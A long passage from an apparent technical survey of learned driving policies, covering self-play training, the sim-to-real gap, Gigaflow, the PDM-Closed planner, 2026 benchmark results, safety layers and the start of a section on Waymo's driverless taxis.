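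The lower rate came with frequent hesitation. The varied policy ran out of time in 23.1% of tests, often because it kept yielding or got into a deadlock. It completed 68.4% of tests, compared with about 77% for the simple policy. Drivers are naturally cautious when they don't know who they are dealing with, as in the yielding equilibrium, where both drivers usually wait. The test was also partly familiar, since the same network controlled the traffic in four of the eight conditions.

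Wei and colleagues reduced the hesitation without human data. Their method rewinds to a point before a failure, retries the scene in several driving styles, and trains the policy to imitate a retry that succeeds without causing new harm to other vehicles. This turned 45.9% of the timeouts in interactive scenes into clean arrivals, compared with 4.9% after the same amount of additional ordinary self-play.

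They also tried adding a human anchor to the varied policy, using a version of Cornelisse and colleagues' method. After a billion more steps, the average score in interactive scenes was 58.7 out of 100, the same as ordinary self-play achieved with the same additional training. In randomly chosen scenes, the anchor raised the average score by 1.7 points. Human data may therefore add less once a population is varied, although a billion steps is a small addition to the 100 billion the policy had already trained for.

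Different reward weights do not necessarily produce different conventions. A cautious driver and an aggressive one can both keep to the left, and if one network controls every driver, they may all follow the same rule about who goes first. Lerer and Peysakhovich similarly thought that training against a mixture of partners would make an agent more robust but would not solve the problem of incompatible conventions. A designer could train several populations separately and mix them, but the policy would still have to work out which convention the driver in front of it was using.

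Moving a driving policy to another city raises the same difficulty. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that adapts the policy by self-play on the new city's map. A map can show a narrow street and its parking bays, but not which driver usually waits. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid world, observing two actions from each driver was enough to determine which side of the road to use. A real city has many more conventions, and some matter only in situations that a short recording is unlikely to include.

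## From a simulator to a real car

A policy that drives well in a simulator usually drives worse in a physical car, even on a copy of the simulated road. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap, and it has four main causes: the real world looks different, the car responds differently to its controls, sensor readings contain errors and arrive late, and the other road users are real people.

### The four parts

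Driving networks also struggle with changes in appearance, like the Doom agent that failed when its walls changed texture. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) first trained policies in two CARLA towns where all the road markings were double lines. On footage from real roads, the policies failed to respond to single lines. The researchers fixed this by building new maps with single lines.

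The easiest remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's looks, physics or traffic during training. If the weather, brightness and blur keep changing, a network can't rely on any one setting, and a real camera image may be one more variation. As in Doom, though, this helps mainly with the features that the designers vary, and random weather would not have taught those policies about single lines.

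Another remedy is semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on, as the 2017 CARLA pipeline did. This removes most details of appearance before the image reaches the policy. The policy then receives the same input for a wet road as for a dry one, provided that the segmentation network labels both correctly. The network can learn to do so from labelled photographs of real streets, which don't have to show good driving.

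Engineers can also make the simulator look more real. HUGSIM reconstructs streets from recorded camera images using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, blurred blobs of colour. It can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that its own much simpler renderer is about 1,000 times faster. This speed matters because self-play needs billions of steps.

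Differences in vehicle dynamics begin with the car's size. At low speed, a car with its front wheels turned by an angle δ follows a path of curvature

κ = tan(δ) / L,

where L is the distance between the axles and the curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. The default CARLA car has an L of 2.875 m. The Ford van that Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, used for their road tests has an L of 3.67 m, so the same wheel angle makes it turn 22% less sharply. Their policy therefore outputs a curvature and a speed, and a small controller works out the wheel angle for the particular vehicle. Calibrating the van and its camera took about 30 minutes.

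Designers can also randomize the dynamics. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave every simulated car a random steering factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The network received this factor as an input, so it learned to adapt to a known steering response, but someone would still have to measure that response on a real car.

Sensing errors arise because many simulators give the policy the exact position of everything nearby, whereas a real car has to estimate it. Huang and colleagues' van built an overhead map of its surroundings from one front camera. In a test on 200 simulated frames with known true maps, the camera-based maps marked 51% of the area as road, when the correct figure was 31%. The vehicles and pedestrians they marked hardly overlapped with the true ones. The researchers narrowed this part of the gap by training the policy further in simulation with the inaccurate maps.

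Delay matters because the car keeps moving while its computer works. The van's computer took 27 milliseconds per decision, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 0.4 m in that time. A vision-language model, a large network that interprets images and text, took 580 milliseconds on the same hardware, and the car would travel 8 m.

The behaviour of other people is the hardest difference between simulation and reality to reduce by engineering the car. A perfect camera and perfect steering would not help a policy that trained with copies of itself and learned conventions human drivers do not share. Training with varied driving styles and recordings of human drivers may help, but the physical tests described below provide little evidence either way because they involved very little negotiation with other drivers.

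### What a 10% steering error does

Steering gain is how sharply a car turns for a given command. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) around a bend with a radius of 50 m, which has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The policy requests exactly that curvature, but the real car's gain is 10% lower than the simulator's, so the car follows a curvature of only 0.018. After a distance of s metres, it has drifted off its line by about

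½ × 0.002 × s².

The car has drifted 10 cm sideways after one second, 40 cm after two and 90 cm after three. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane in just under three seconds.

That calculation assumes that the policy never notices the drift. Suppose instead that it corrects its steering. For every metre that the car is outside its line, the policy requests an extra 0.01 of curvature, and for every radian that the car points too far outward, an extra 0.2, which damps any swinging. The car stops drifting at the distance e where its actual curvature matches the road's:

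0.9 × (0.02 + 0.01e) = 0.02,

so e is 0.22 m. The car stays in its lane, 22 cm wide of its line, although nobody told the policy that the gain was wrong. Removing the last 22 cm usually takes some form of memory, since the policy has to add steering gradually for as long as the error persists.

Stronger corrections would also reduce the offset, but they must arrive sooner. With the settings above, the car swings more and more widely if corrections arrive more than about 0.7 seconds late. Quadrupling the first correction and doubling the second cuts the offset to less than 6 cm, but lowers that limit to about 0.35 seconds. A vision-language model that took 0.58 seconds would be too slow for these corrections, so a slow computer also makes an error in the dynamics harder to correct.

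### A full-size car in 2019

Osiński and colleagues tested ten variants of a driving policy on a full-size passenger car in more than 400 drives. The car drove at 15 to 30 km/h on nine routes with a combined length of about 2.5 km.

The basic network received a small image from one front camera, the segmentation of that image, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn left". It set only the steering, ten times a second, while an ordinary controller held the speed constant. A typical policy trained by reinforcement learning on about 115 days of simulated driving, with a reward for following a set path. The training maps included copies of four of the nine routes.

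The researchers measured the percentage of each route that the car drove without the safety driver taking over. The basic variant did very well. A variant trained with less visual randomization did worst of the ten, which is good evidence that domain randomization helped on a real road. A variant that received the segmentation without the camera image did only slightly worse than the basic one.

Randomizing the dynamics did not help. Two variants trained with random steering gain, delay and sensor noise both drove poorly. One had memory, so it could in principle have inferred how its car was responding, but it did slightly worse than the other. The researchers suspected that their random ranges were a poor match for the real car, or that the network with memory had overfitted to the simulator. They had already matched the simulator's maximum steering angle and steering delay to the car's,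 which may have left less for randomization to fix.

Among the policies that drove reasonably well, simulation scores predicted road performance poorly. A simple open-loop measure seemed to work better. The researchers compared each policy's steering with a human's, frame by frame, on recordings from seven of the routes, and policies that steered more like the human tended to need less help. The evidence was statistically weak, but the result is plausible because the recordings contained real images, which the closed-loop simulator could not provide.

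One training mistake carried over to the real car. The checkpoints on one training route were too far apart, so the path between two of them cut across the kerb on a bend. The researchers discovered this when the real car cut across the kerb too.

The simulator contained no moving cars or pedestrians, and the only traffic rule in training was to stay in lane. The real roads had traffic, so the safety driver had orders to take over whenever a situation looked risky. The experiment therefore showed that a network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation can steer a real car along a route, but did not test whether such a network can deal with traffic.

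### A van in Wisconsin

Huang and colleagues let the network control speed as well as steering. They trained it in one CARLA town with simulated cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, then ran it on the van in Madison, Wisconsin, without further training. The segmentation network had learned from real street photographs, but the driving policy had used no real data.

Researchers compared two policies that differed only in their training rewards. VLM-RL's reward came partly from an image-and-text model that scored whether a scene looked more like a clear road or a collision. DriveVLM-RL's reward also used a larger vision-language model to interpret specific hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing. Neither model was used for driving. Each policy attempted each of three tasks 20 times, all on the same day in December 2025.

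| Task | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Get past a parked vehicle and cones | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop at a stop sign, with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The difference on the first task could be due to chance, but the differences on the other two are too large for that. On the stop-sign task, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. A better reward in simulation evidently produced better driving in the real world, but DriveVLM-RL still needed intervention in one stop-sign attempt in five, which is too often for driving without supervision.

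The tests were also easy. The van drove at no more than 15 km/h along a route that a person had driven beforehand. A separate safety layer could brake if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane, so this layer, rather than the policy, may have caused some of the stops. When the researchers replayed recorded images from the stop-sign task through DriveVLM-RL, a pedestrian's presence lowered its requested speed by only 2.4 km/h, from 32.4 to 30.0. A replay is an imperfect substitute for driving, but such a small reduction makes it less likely that the policy caused the stops.

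DriveVLM-RL did much worse on longer simulated routes through dense traffic. With a perfect overhead map and direct control of the simulated car, it succeeded on 57% of routes. Its success rate fell to 37% when it had to output a curvature and a speed, and to 27% when it also had to use the map built from camera images. In the final version, 9 of 30 drives ended in a collision and 13 in a red-light violation.

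DriveVLM-RL succeeded at most 10% of the time in four towns it had not trained in, even with the perfect map. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method deals with differences in sensing and dynamics, but that unfamiliar road layouts are a separate problem that needs more varied training. The van's 75% to 90% success rates therefore don't show how well it would drive in a new neighbourhood.

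### From object lists to camera images

The best-known self-play policies, such as Gigaflow's, receive an exact list of nearby vehicles and lanes, while a real car has camera images instead. Three projects from 2026 tried to close this gap, but none of them drove a real car.

Xiong and colleagues separated learning to drive from learning to see. They first trained a policy by self-play for 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, using lists of what was around the car as input. They then froze the part that chooses actions and replaced the parts that process the lists with a vision network. They trained this network on about 51 hours of real camera frames, each paired with a list of the same kind. For every frame, the frozen policy chose an action based on the list, and the vision network learned to produce the same choice from the image, without having to copy the human driver's actions.

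In HUGSIM's reconstructed scenes, the camera policy scored 0.490 out of 1, close to the 0.520 of the original policy with its exact lists. The best competing camera system scored 0.452. The comparison is slightly uneven because Xiong and colleagues had to adapt two components of the score to a policy that outputs single actions instead of planned paths. The small loss is more impressive because the training and test recordings came from different datasets with different camera set-ups.

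The policy never learned to use information that its object lists left out. Xiong and colleagues give brake lights and hand signals as examples, and plan to add them through further training on real data. A camera can easily detect a brake light, but the frozen policy has not learned to respond to it.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* adds an intermediate step. A policy that receives lists of objects teaches a student policy that receives simple images, in which cars are plain boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. The student controls every car, and at each step the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from there, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, the researchers retrain the student's vision on pairs of real and simple images of the same scene and leave its planning part unchanged.

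Freezing the planning part turned out to be important, as did training the vision part to produce the same internal signals for both images in a pair. With both measures, a version that outputs a single path scored 33.2 out of 100 in HUGSIM. Without the matching of internal signals it scored 18.5, and without either measure 15.8. The same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 20.7. For a more elaborate network that chooses among many paths, self-play had a much smaller advantage over imitation, 38.5 to 35.7. (These figures can't be compared with Xiong and colleagues', who used a different set of scenes.)

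Both camera policies scored poorly in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles may try to hit the car. They tended to drive cautiously and fail to finish. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the imitation-trained network did better in these scenes, often by driving fast enough to escape. Over the whole test, however, it collided at an average speed of 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the self-play policy.

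A student can also learn the wrong behavior when its teacher has information the student lacks. If the teacher brakes for a car hidden behind a building, the student has to copy a decision that nothing in its image explains. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Pictura* by training a policy named Alberti without a teacher. Alberti learned by self-play directly from the images of four simulated cameras, each only 96 by 54 pixels, over about 35 million km.

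The effect was clearest at blind corners. Alberti and a policy with object lists each took over a car from the same positions. Alberti slowed down before the corner whether or not another car was hidden behind it. The policy with lists sped up when no car was there, because its input showed that the way was clear. A policy without memory or search can therefore learn to be careful about what it cannot see, if its training inputs leave out the hidden information.

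However, Alberti receives only the current images and has no memory of earlier ones. When the researchers moved a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, Alberti's braking response faded to nothing as she disappeared. The network would therefore treat the van with a child behind it like any other van.

In ordinary simulated traffic, Alberti had a collision rate of 6.0%, compared with 3.7% for a policy that used object lists without some of the facts a camera can't measure. Alberti also ran far more red lights, perhaps because a traffic light covers only a few pixels in its images. On real road layouts from the Waymo dataset, Alberti reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the policy with full object lists. However, the images were simple renderings. Yin and colleagues leave adapting Alberti to real cameras for later work.

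These projects have made camera-based self-play practical and tested two of the policies on realistic images. They have yet to test how the policies handle steering errors, mechanical delay or reactions from real people. Osiński and colleagues found that simulation scores predicted real-world driving poorly, even though their policies had a much simpler task.

### From games to physical machines

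Tools and methods from games have already reached real cars. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, software made for building video games. The image-processing part of Osiński and colleagues' network came from IMPALA, which DeepMind had tested on Atari games and on tasks in a 3D world built with the Quake III engine. But the researchers trained their network from scratch on simulated driving, so the car used nothing that a network had learned by playing a game.

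Some companies also hope to transfer what networks learn from games, because games provide so much data. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are roughly fragments of words. Recordings of robots at work are far scarcer, but people record an enormous amount of first-person gameplay.

General Intuition is a prominent example. In June, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company planned to train agents on 2 billion game clips a year and had rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its data. The clips come from a sister company, Medal, whose recording software has more than 17 million monthly users, as Mobilegamer.biz (2026) reported in *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation*. In September, *General Intuition raises another $220M at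 $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reported that the company was starting to make its models available.

These figures show that the company has plenty of data and optimistic investors, but they are not evidence that a network trained on game clips can control a physical machine. Player-1's transfer was also only between games.

A convincing test would compare three copies of the same network. One would train first on game clips, another on the same amount of ordinary video, and the third on neither. All three would then train on the same recordings from a real robot or car and control that machine on unfamiliar tasks. If the first copy did best, it would have learned something useful from game play that it could not have learned from ordinary video.

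A network could plausibly learn from first-person games to judge distances, find a way around obstacles and keep track of its position as the view changes. It is less likely to learn caution from them. Players probably save clips of their most exciting moments, and few of those are likely to show someone slowing down beside a parked van in case a child steps out.

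## Can a driving policy do without a planner?

Gigaflow, Apple's self-play system, is the best evidence that a car does not have to plan its movements. Its network has no memory and does not search, but in 2025 it beat the previous best systems on three simulated driving benchmarks without training on any human driving.

### How Gigaflow learned

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a simulator that ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world held up to 150 road users on a stretched, sheared or mirrored version of one of eight town maps. Every road user started at a random place and had to reach a random destination, sometimes through waypoints. Merges and jams arose from so many road users trying to reach their destinations, without anyone scripting traffic situations.

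One network controlled all the agents, choosing one of 12 actions for each of them every 0.3 seconds. Each action combined one of four changes to forward acceleration with one of three changes to sideways acceleration. The reward had nine terms, including points for reaching waypoints and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements and crossing a stop line on red.

Each agent had random weights on most of these terms. Some agents drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each agent had access to its own weights but not to those of other agents, so it had to cope with drivers whose habits it could not see. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to notice other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason.

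Most of this driving soon became routine, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Gigaflow dealt with it by training a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an agent would collect from each situation. If an action turned out about as well as the critic predicted, the software discarded the example. This removed about 80% of the data and made training 2.3 times faster. In shorter experiments, training without the filter also levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA test. Self-play can therefore find many informative moments without a person labelling them.

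The full run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days and cost less than $8,000 at public cloud prices. It contained almost 300,000 times as much driving time as the A3C agent had when it failed in CARLA in 2017.

Gigaflow's policy is reactive, but it learned in training to account for distant consequences. Its discount factor of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, or five minutes, and a reward one minute away keeps 82% of its weight. When the researchers blocked a road 156 m ahead, the car took another route. According to decision theory, a reactive policy can account for such consequences when the agent observes everything relevant.

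Discounting also favors arriving sooner, so if a red light lasts long enough, running it can earn more reward than waiting. The researchers therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. The policy still waited at longer lights in the tests, which they attribute to its being reactive, meaning that it has no memory and cannot tell how long it has waited.

### The scores and the failures

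The table compares Gigaflow with the best earlier system on each test. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA comparison is reasonably fair because the earlier system was a hand-designed driver that also received exact positions from the simulator. The CARLA routes are 1 to 3 km long and take several minutes, while the nuPlan and Waymax scenes are recorded from real driving and last about 15 seconds or less. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the overall Waymax score themselves.

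In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because a simulated car drove into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision already under way. In CARLA, they attributed 33% of infractions to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, 20% to people or cyclists darting into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights.

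The team published videos of all these failures, but it was judging its own system. Once someone darts out, a collision may be unavoidable, even though a driver who had slowed down earlier would have stopped in time.

In one test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. It drove among copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, used orderly traffic lights, and made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The result shows that careful copies almost never hit one another. It is much weaker evidence about driving among people, since the self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues tested hit unfamiliar drivers far more often than it hit its own copies.

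### What the policy was given

Gigaflow's network received the exact position, size, direction and speed of road users up to 200 m away. In training it received only the 20 nearest, including any hidden behind walls or parked vans. It also received the lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, along with its own car's response to the controls and a reward whose terms and ranges the designers had chosen by hand.

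The map also included the distance to the goal from each point on the nearby lanes. The designers had computed these distances in advance with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A* without the estimate of the remaining distance. The network could follow the lanes along which the distance fell. Gigaflow therefore uses no planner to move through traffic, but it still relies on a search for its route.

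The results show that game-style training can produce good driving in simulation, and that a reactive policy can drive well there. The Tartu group used a similar method with far less training and scored lower, which shows only that the result is hard to reproduce with so little training.

The premise about simulators and most of the premise about hidden facts still hold. Gigaflow had to cope with drivers whose intentions it couldn't see, and obstacles sometimes appear at the last moment in the real recordings in nuPlan and Waymax. But Gigaflow has no memory, so it could not remember a child who had walked behind a van. Its success also doesn't make a Doom victory better evidence about driving, because Gigaflow learned to drive by practising driving.

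### How an explicit planner works

For several years, the standard opponent for learned policies has been PDM-Closed, a planner made almost entirely of handwritten rules. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, developed it for nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. PDM-Closed repeats these steps:

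1. A search of the map finds the lanes that lead to the destination and the line down their centre.
2. The planner predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
3. It proposes 15 paths, combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, 1 m to its left and 1 m to its right.
4. It simulates the car's movement along each path for four seconds.
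5. It scores the paths for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort.
6. It follows the best path briefly, or brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing 20 m ahead and will be in the car's lane in two seconds. At 10 m/s, the car would reach her just then, so the planner rejects that path. On a slower path, the car would arrive after she has crossed, and the planner will probably choose the fastest path that lets her cross first.

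The speed along each path comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following another vehicle:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v_0)^4 − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v_0 its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the target gap. With a = 1 m/s², a car at half its target speed, with a target gap of 10 m and an actual gap of 20 m, accelerates at 0.69 m/s². If the actual gap shrinks to 10 m, the car begins to slow down very slightly.

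On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 in traffic that reacted to it. The best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues compared it with scored 72, and the formula alone scored 77. An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to the later part of the path, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The correction changes only points more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's steering controller doesn't use, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

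The next three entries combined a learned model with an optimizer, a collision check or game theory. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) concluded from the challenge that learned planners needed this kind of extra processing to drive well in closed-loop tests.

PDM-Closed had some advantages that would not carry over to a road. It chose paths using a scoring rule that closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade planners. It also cannot change lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced InterPlan, a harder set of scenes with roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. PDM-Closed scored highest of the methods in the paper's main comparison, but it scored only 42.

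PDM-Closed did worse with jaywalkers than the simple car-following formula. The InterPlan study notes that it evaluates possible speeds over only two seconds, although the original design simulated four. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 m in two seconds but needs 48 m to stop if it brakes gently at 2 m/s². A planner with that horizon therefore detects a collision only when it is too late to brake gently. Explicit planning can thus take less of the future into account than a reactive policy trained with a five-minute horizon.

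### The same tests in 2026

Two newer systems have beaten PDM-Closed without using it to drive. *TerraZero* trained a network of about 3.5 million parameters by self-play on real maps, to which it added roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and some vehicles driven by rule-based planners. The policy has no memory and no fallback planner.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, used reinforcement learning to train a policy named DriveRL. DriveRL started from recorded nuPlan scenes and drove mostly among replayed or rule-based vehicles. It receives only the last 0.8 seconds of other road users' movements. The table gives scores in reactive traffic. Test14-hard is a set of 272 difficult nuPlan scenes.

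| System | How it chooses | Val14 | Test14-hard | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Explicit planner | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 proposals | Explicit planner with more paths | 91.6 | – | 63.7 |
| Gigaflow | Reactive policy | 93.8 | – | – |
| TerraZero | Reactive policy | 94.2 | – | 70.9 |
| DriveRL | Policy with 0.8 s of history | 94.3 | 89.2 | – |
| DriveRL with search | Policy and short search | 94.5 | 89.2 | – |

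The differences on Val14 mean little. Distelzweig and colleagues show that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve the benchmark. The two 2026 papers also report different scores for the reinforcement learner CaRL, 93.1 in *DriveZero* and 90.6 in *TerraZero*. That gap is as large as the one between PDM-Closed and the best system in the table.

Val14 is also far too short to measure safety, since all its scenes together last less than five hours. Gigaflow had 15 collisions in them, or one every 19 minutes, and its developers traced nearly all of these to faulty scenes or pedestrians who could not react. A test that itself causes so many collisions cannot distinguish a car that crashes once in 100 hours from one that crashes once in 10,000.

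InterPlan provides better evidence. TerraZero scored 70.9 on InterPlan's 80 official scenes and 71.3 on a larger set of 335, where the best earlier learned planner scored 61.8. This shows that a reactive policy can handle roadworks and jaywalkers in simulation better than a leading planner. However, TerraZero's training scenes contained the same kinds of hazard, so InterPlan was a less novel test for it than for PDM-Closed. TerraZero's main weakness was slow progress.

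DriveRL also scored higher than recordings of the human drivers. The comparison is unfair in reactive traffic, because a recording cannot respond when other cars move differently than they did in the original scene. The recordings' score on Val14 falls from 93.5 in non-reactive traffic to 80.3 in reactive traffic.

nuPlan's score also ignores red lights. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team gave a policy a penalty for running them. Its violations, counted only in scenes where the human driver had complied, fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but its benchmark score fell in all six tests, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The DriveRL policy in the table had no such penalty.

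Xiaomi has also run a version of DriveRL on a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. That version was trained with self-play on the company's own scenes and got information about its surroundings from the cars' detection and mapping software. The demonstration is direct evidence that such a policy can control a real car in traffic, but it does not establish how often the policy fails.

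TerraZero has not been tested on physical vehicles, and its developers leave that step for future work. It needs detailed maps and exact information about its surroundings.

### What search adds

DriveRL provides a clean test of search because the same trained network can drive with or without it. The network first picks its preferred action, then samples up to 63 alternatives. For each one, the software simulates five steps, with the network choosing the later actions and other vehicles continuing to turn and accelerate as they are doing now. It scores each alternative by

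r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ⁴r_4 + γ⁵V(o_5),

where the r terms are the simulated rewards and V is the critic's estimate of everything after that. The car switches to the best alternative only if its score beats the preferred action's by a fixed margin.

Search raised the average score over six tests from 93.01 to 93.57. With only eight candidates, the gain was 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement came in the three tests where other cars replayed their recorded movements. The average gain there was about 1.0 point, compared with 0.1 in reactive traffic. This makes sense because the search assumes that other vehicles will ignore the car, as replayed vehicles do. Distelzweig and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated their policy's actions against a fixed forecast.

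The candidates run in parallel, so adding more mainly increases the computing power needed. Looking further ahead causes more delay because each simulated step has to wait for the previous one. *DriveZero* does not report this delay in milliseconds. In tests by Dauner and colleagues, PDM-Closed took 91 milliseconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 m. A simple learned planner took 7 milliseconds, or 0.1 m of travel at the same speed.

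Search and scoring help planners trained by imitation much more than policies trained by reinforcement learning. *TerraZero* lists results for FlowDrive, a 2025 planner that learned from human driving. FlowDrive's score rose from 85.4 to 93.0 on Val14 and from 37.0 to 44.1 on InterPlan when it was given extra guidance and used PDM's scoring rule to choose among its paths. Imitation learning doesn't train a planner on the consequences of its own choices, so checking those choices before acting catches many mistakes. Reinforcement learning has already removed most of those mistakes during training. Part of FlowDrive's gain on Val14 also comes from PDM's scoring rule being similar to the benchmark's.

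The quality of the paths a planner considers matters more than how well it predicts what other road users will do. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave planners perfect predictions and found that they drove no better. If a planner can only follow its lane and the lane is blocked, all its paths fail however accurate the prediction is. The score of SPDM, the improved version of PDM in the table, rose from 42.0 to 63.7 on InterPlan when it considered 60 paths instead of 15, but fell by 0.7 points on Val14.

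### World models and written reasoning

A learned world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, so designers don't have to write the prediction rules. A policy can use one while driving or only during training. *DriveZero* cites several systems, including Think2Drive and Raw2Drive, that train their policies inside a world model. Training this way is more efficient and need not add any delay on the road.

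Evidence about using world models at decision time is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparing whole systems. On NAVSIM, *DriveZero* lists two systems built around world models, Epona at 86.2 and DriveLaW at 89.1. AutoVLA, which can reason before it acts, also scored 89.1. DriveZero's own camera network scored 94.8, which shows that neither a world model nor reasoning is necessary for a high score on this test. The ranking does not isolate the effect of either, because the systems also differ in their networks, training data and teachers.

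DriveZero's camera network has features of both a policy and a planner. It learned to copy DriveRL's paths from camera images. It proposes 64 paths, predicts a safety and progress score for each, and picks the best. Like a planner, it compares possible paths, but it estimates their consequences in a single pass through the network instead of simulating them.

A more direct way to add a language model to PDM-Closed is to have it guide the planner. *TerraZero* lists InterPlan scores for this arrangement of 40 with GPT-3.5, 48 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 53 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone. These language models are older, and with only 80 scenes the smaller differences may be due to chance. The best of these scores is still well below TerraZero's 70.9.

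Delay is a more serious problem here than it is for search, because the vision-language model that Huang and colleagues timed took more than half a second per decision. A fast planner or policy can keep driving while the slower model runs. Written reasoning therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to go around a stopped truck, but it is too slow for reacting to a child who steps into the road.

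A policy may also make predictions internally, without an added module. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used linear probes, simple readouts trained on a network's internal signals, and found information about where other vehicles would go and about the car's own planned path. Replacing wrong internal predictions with correct ones reduced collisions in the internal plans. But in near-collisions, the networks attended to the critical vehicle too late.

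### A learned policy with a separate safety layer

Many designs take a middle position, in which a learned policy drives and a separate program checks its choices. The program predicts the next few seconds if the car carries out the policy's action. If the car would come too close to something, the program substitutes a safer action, usually braking. It can be much simpler than a full planner because it only has to reject bad actions, and engineers can inspect its rules.

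Such a layer made a large difference when Smirnova and colleagues constrained CaRL to obey traffic signs, though their constraints had direct access to the rules.

Distelzweig and colleagues reversed the roles of planner and policy. In their hybrid, the planner PDM-Closed drives, and a self-play policy takes over only when all 15 of the planner's paths score zero. In highly interactive scenes with rule-based traffic, the planner alone scored 24, the policy alone 45 and the hybrid 57. Some of the hybrid's gain over the policy may reflect better comfort and lane position rather than better foresight, because the benchmark counts both and the policy's reward had ignored them. Among cautious drivers, the hybrid scored 39 and the policy alone 40. On InterPlan, the hybrid scored 43.2, barely above the policy's 42.1.

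A layer adds less safety if it fails at the same moments as the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy makes a dangerous choice every 10,000 km and the layer misses 1% of dangerous choices. If the two fail independently, a dangerous choice gets through once every million km. But if one dangerous choice in ten happens because the car's sensors missed an object, and the layer relies on the same sensors, it will miss all of those, and a dangerous choice will get through about every 92,000 km. Giving the layer its own sensors would then help more than improving its rules.

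An ordinary collision check can't account for a child hidden behind a van, because neither the policy nor the safety layer has detected her. The layer can still limit the car's speed according to how far ahead its sensors have a clear view, whether or not anyone is behind the van. This limit provides some of the caution that a memoryless policy may not have learned.

Layers can also intervene too often. If a layer predicts that everyone will keep moving at their current speed and in the same direction, the car would brake for almost every pedestrian walking toward the kerb, although most of them stop there. A longer forecast produces more of these false alarms, but a shorter one leaves the car less time to stop.

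Adding a layer after training also puts the policy in unfamiliar situations, such as standing still in the middle of a merge it had started. Designers can avoid this by running the layer during training, but the policy may then learn to rely on the layer to brake. Penalizing the policy for every intervention would discourage this, but the designers would also have to choose a weight for that penalty.

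## What driverless taxis on public roads show

Driverless taxis test the policy, planner and safety layer together, with real sensors and real people, whereas simulations can test each one separately. The main source of evidence is Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which operates in 15 American cities and provides more than half a million rides a week (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

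### How the cars decide

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to the company, learned networks identify what is around the car, predict where other road users may go and generate possible paths. A path must pass a separate check before the car follows it. In unclear situations, the car can also request advice from remote staff, who do not steer it. Waymo tests its software over billions of simulated miles, where engineers can replay a difficult moment and change what the other road users do.

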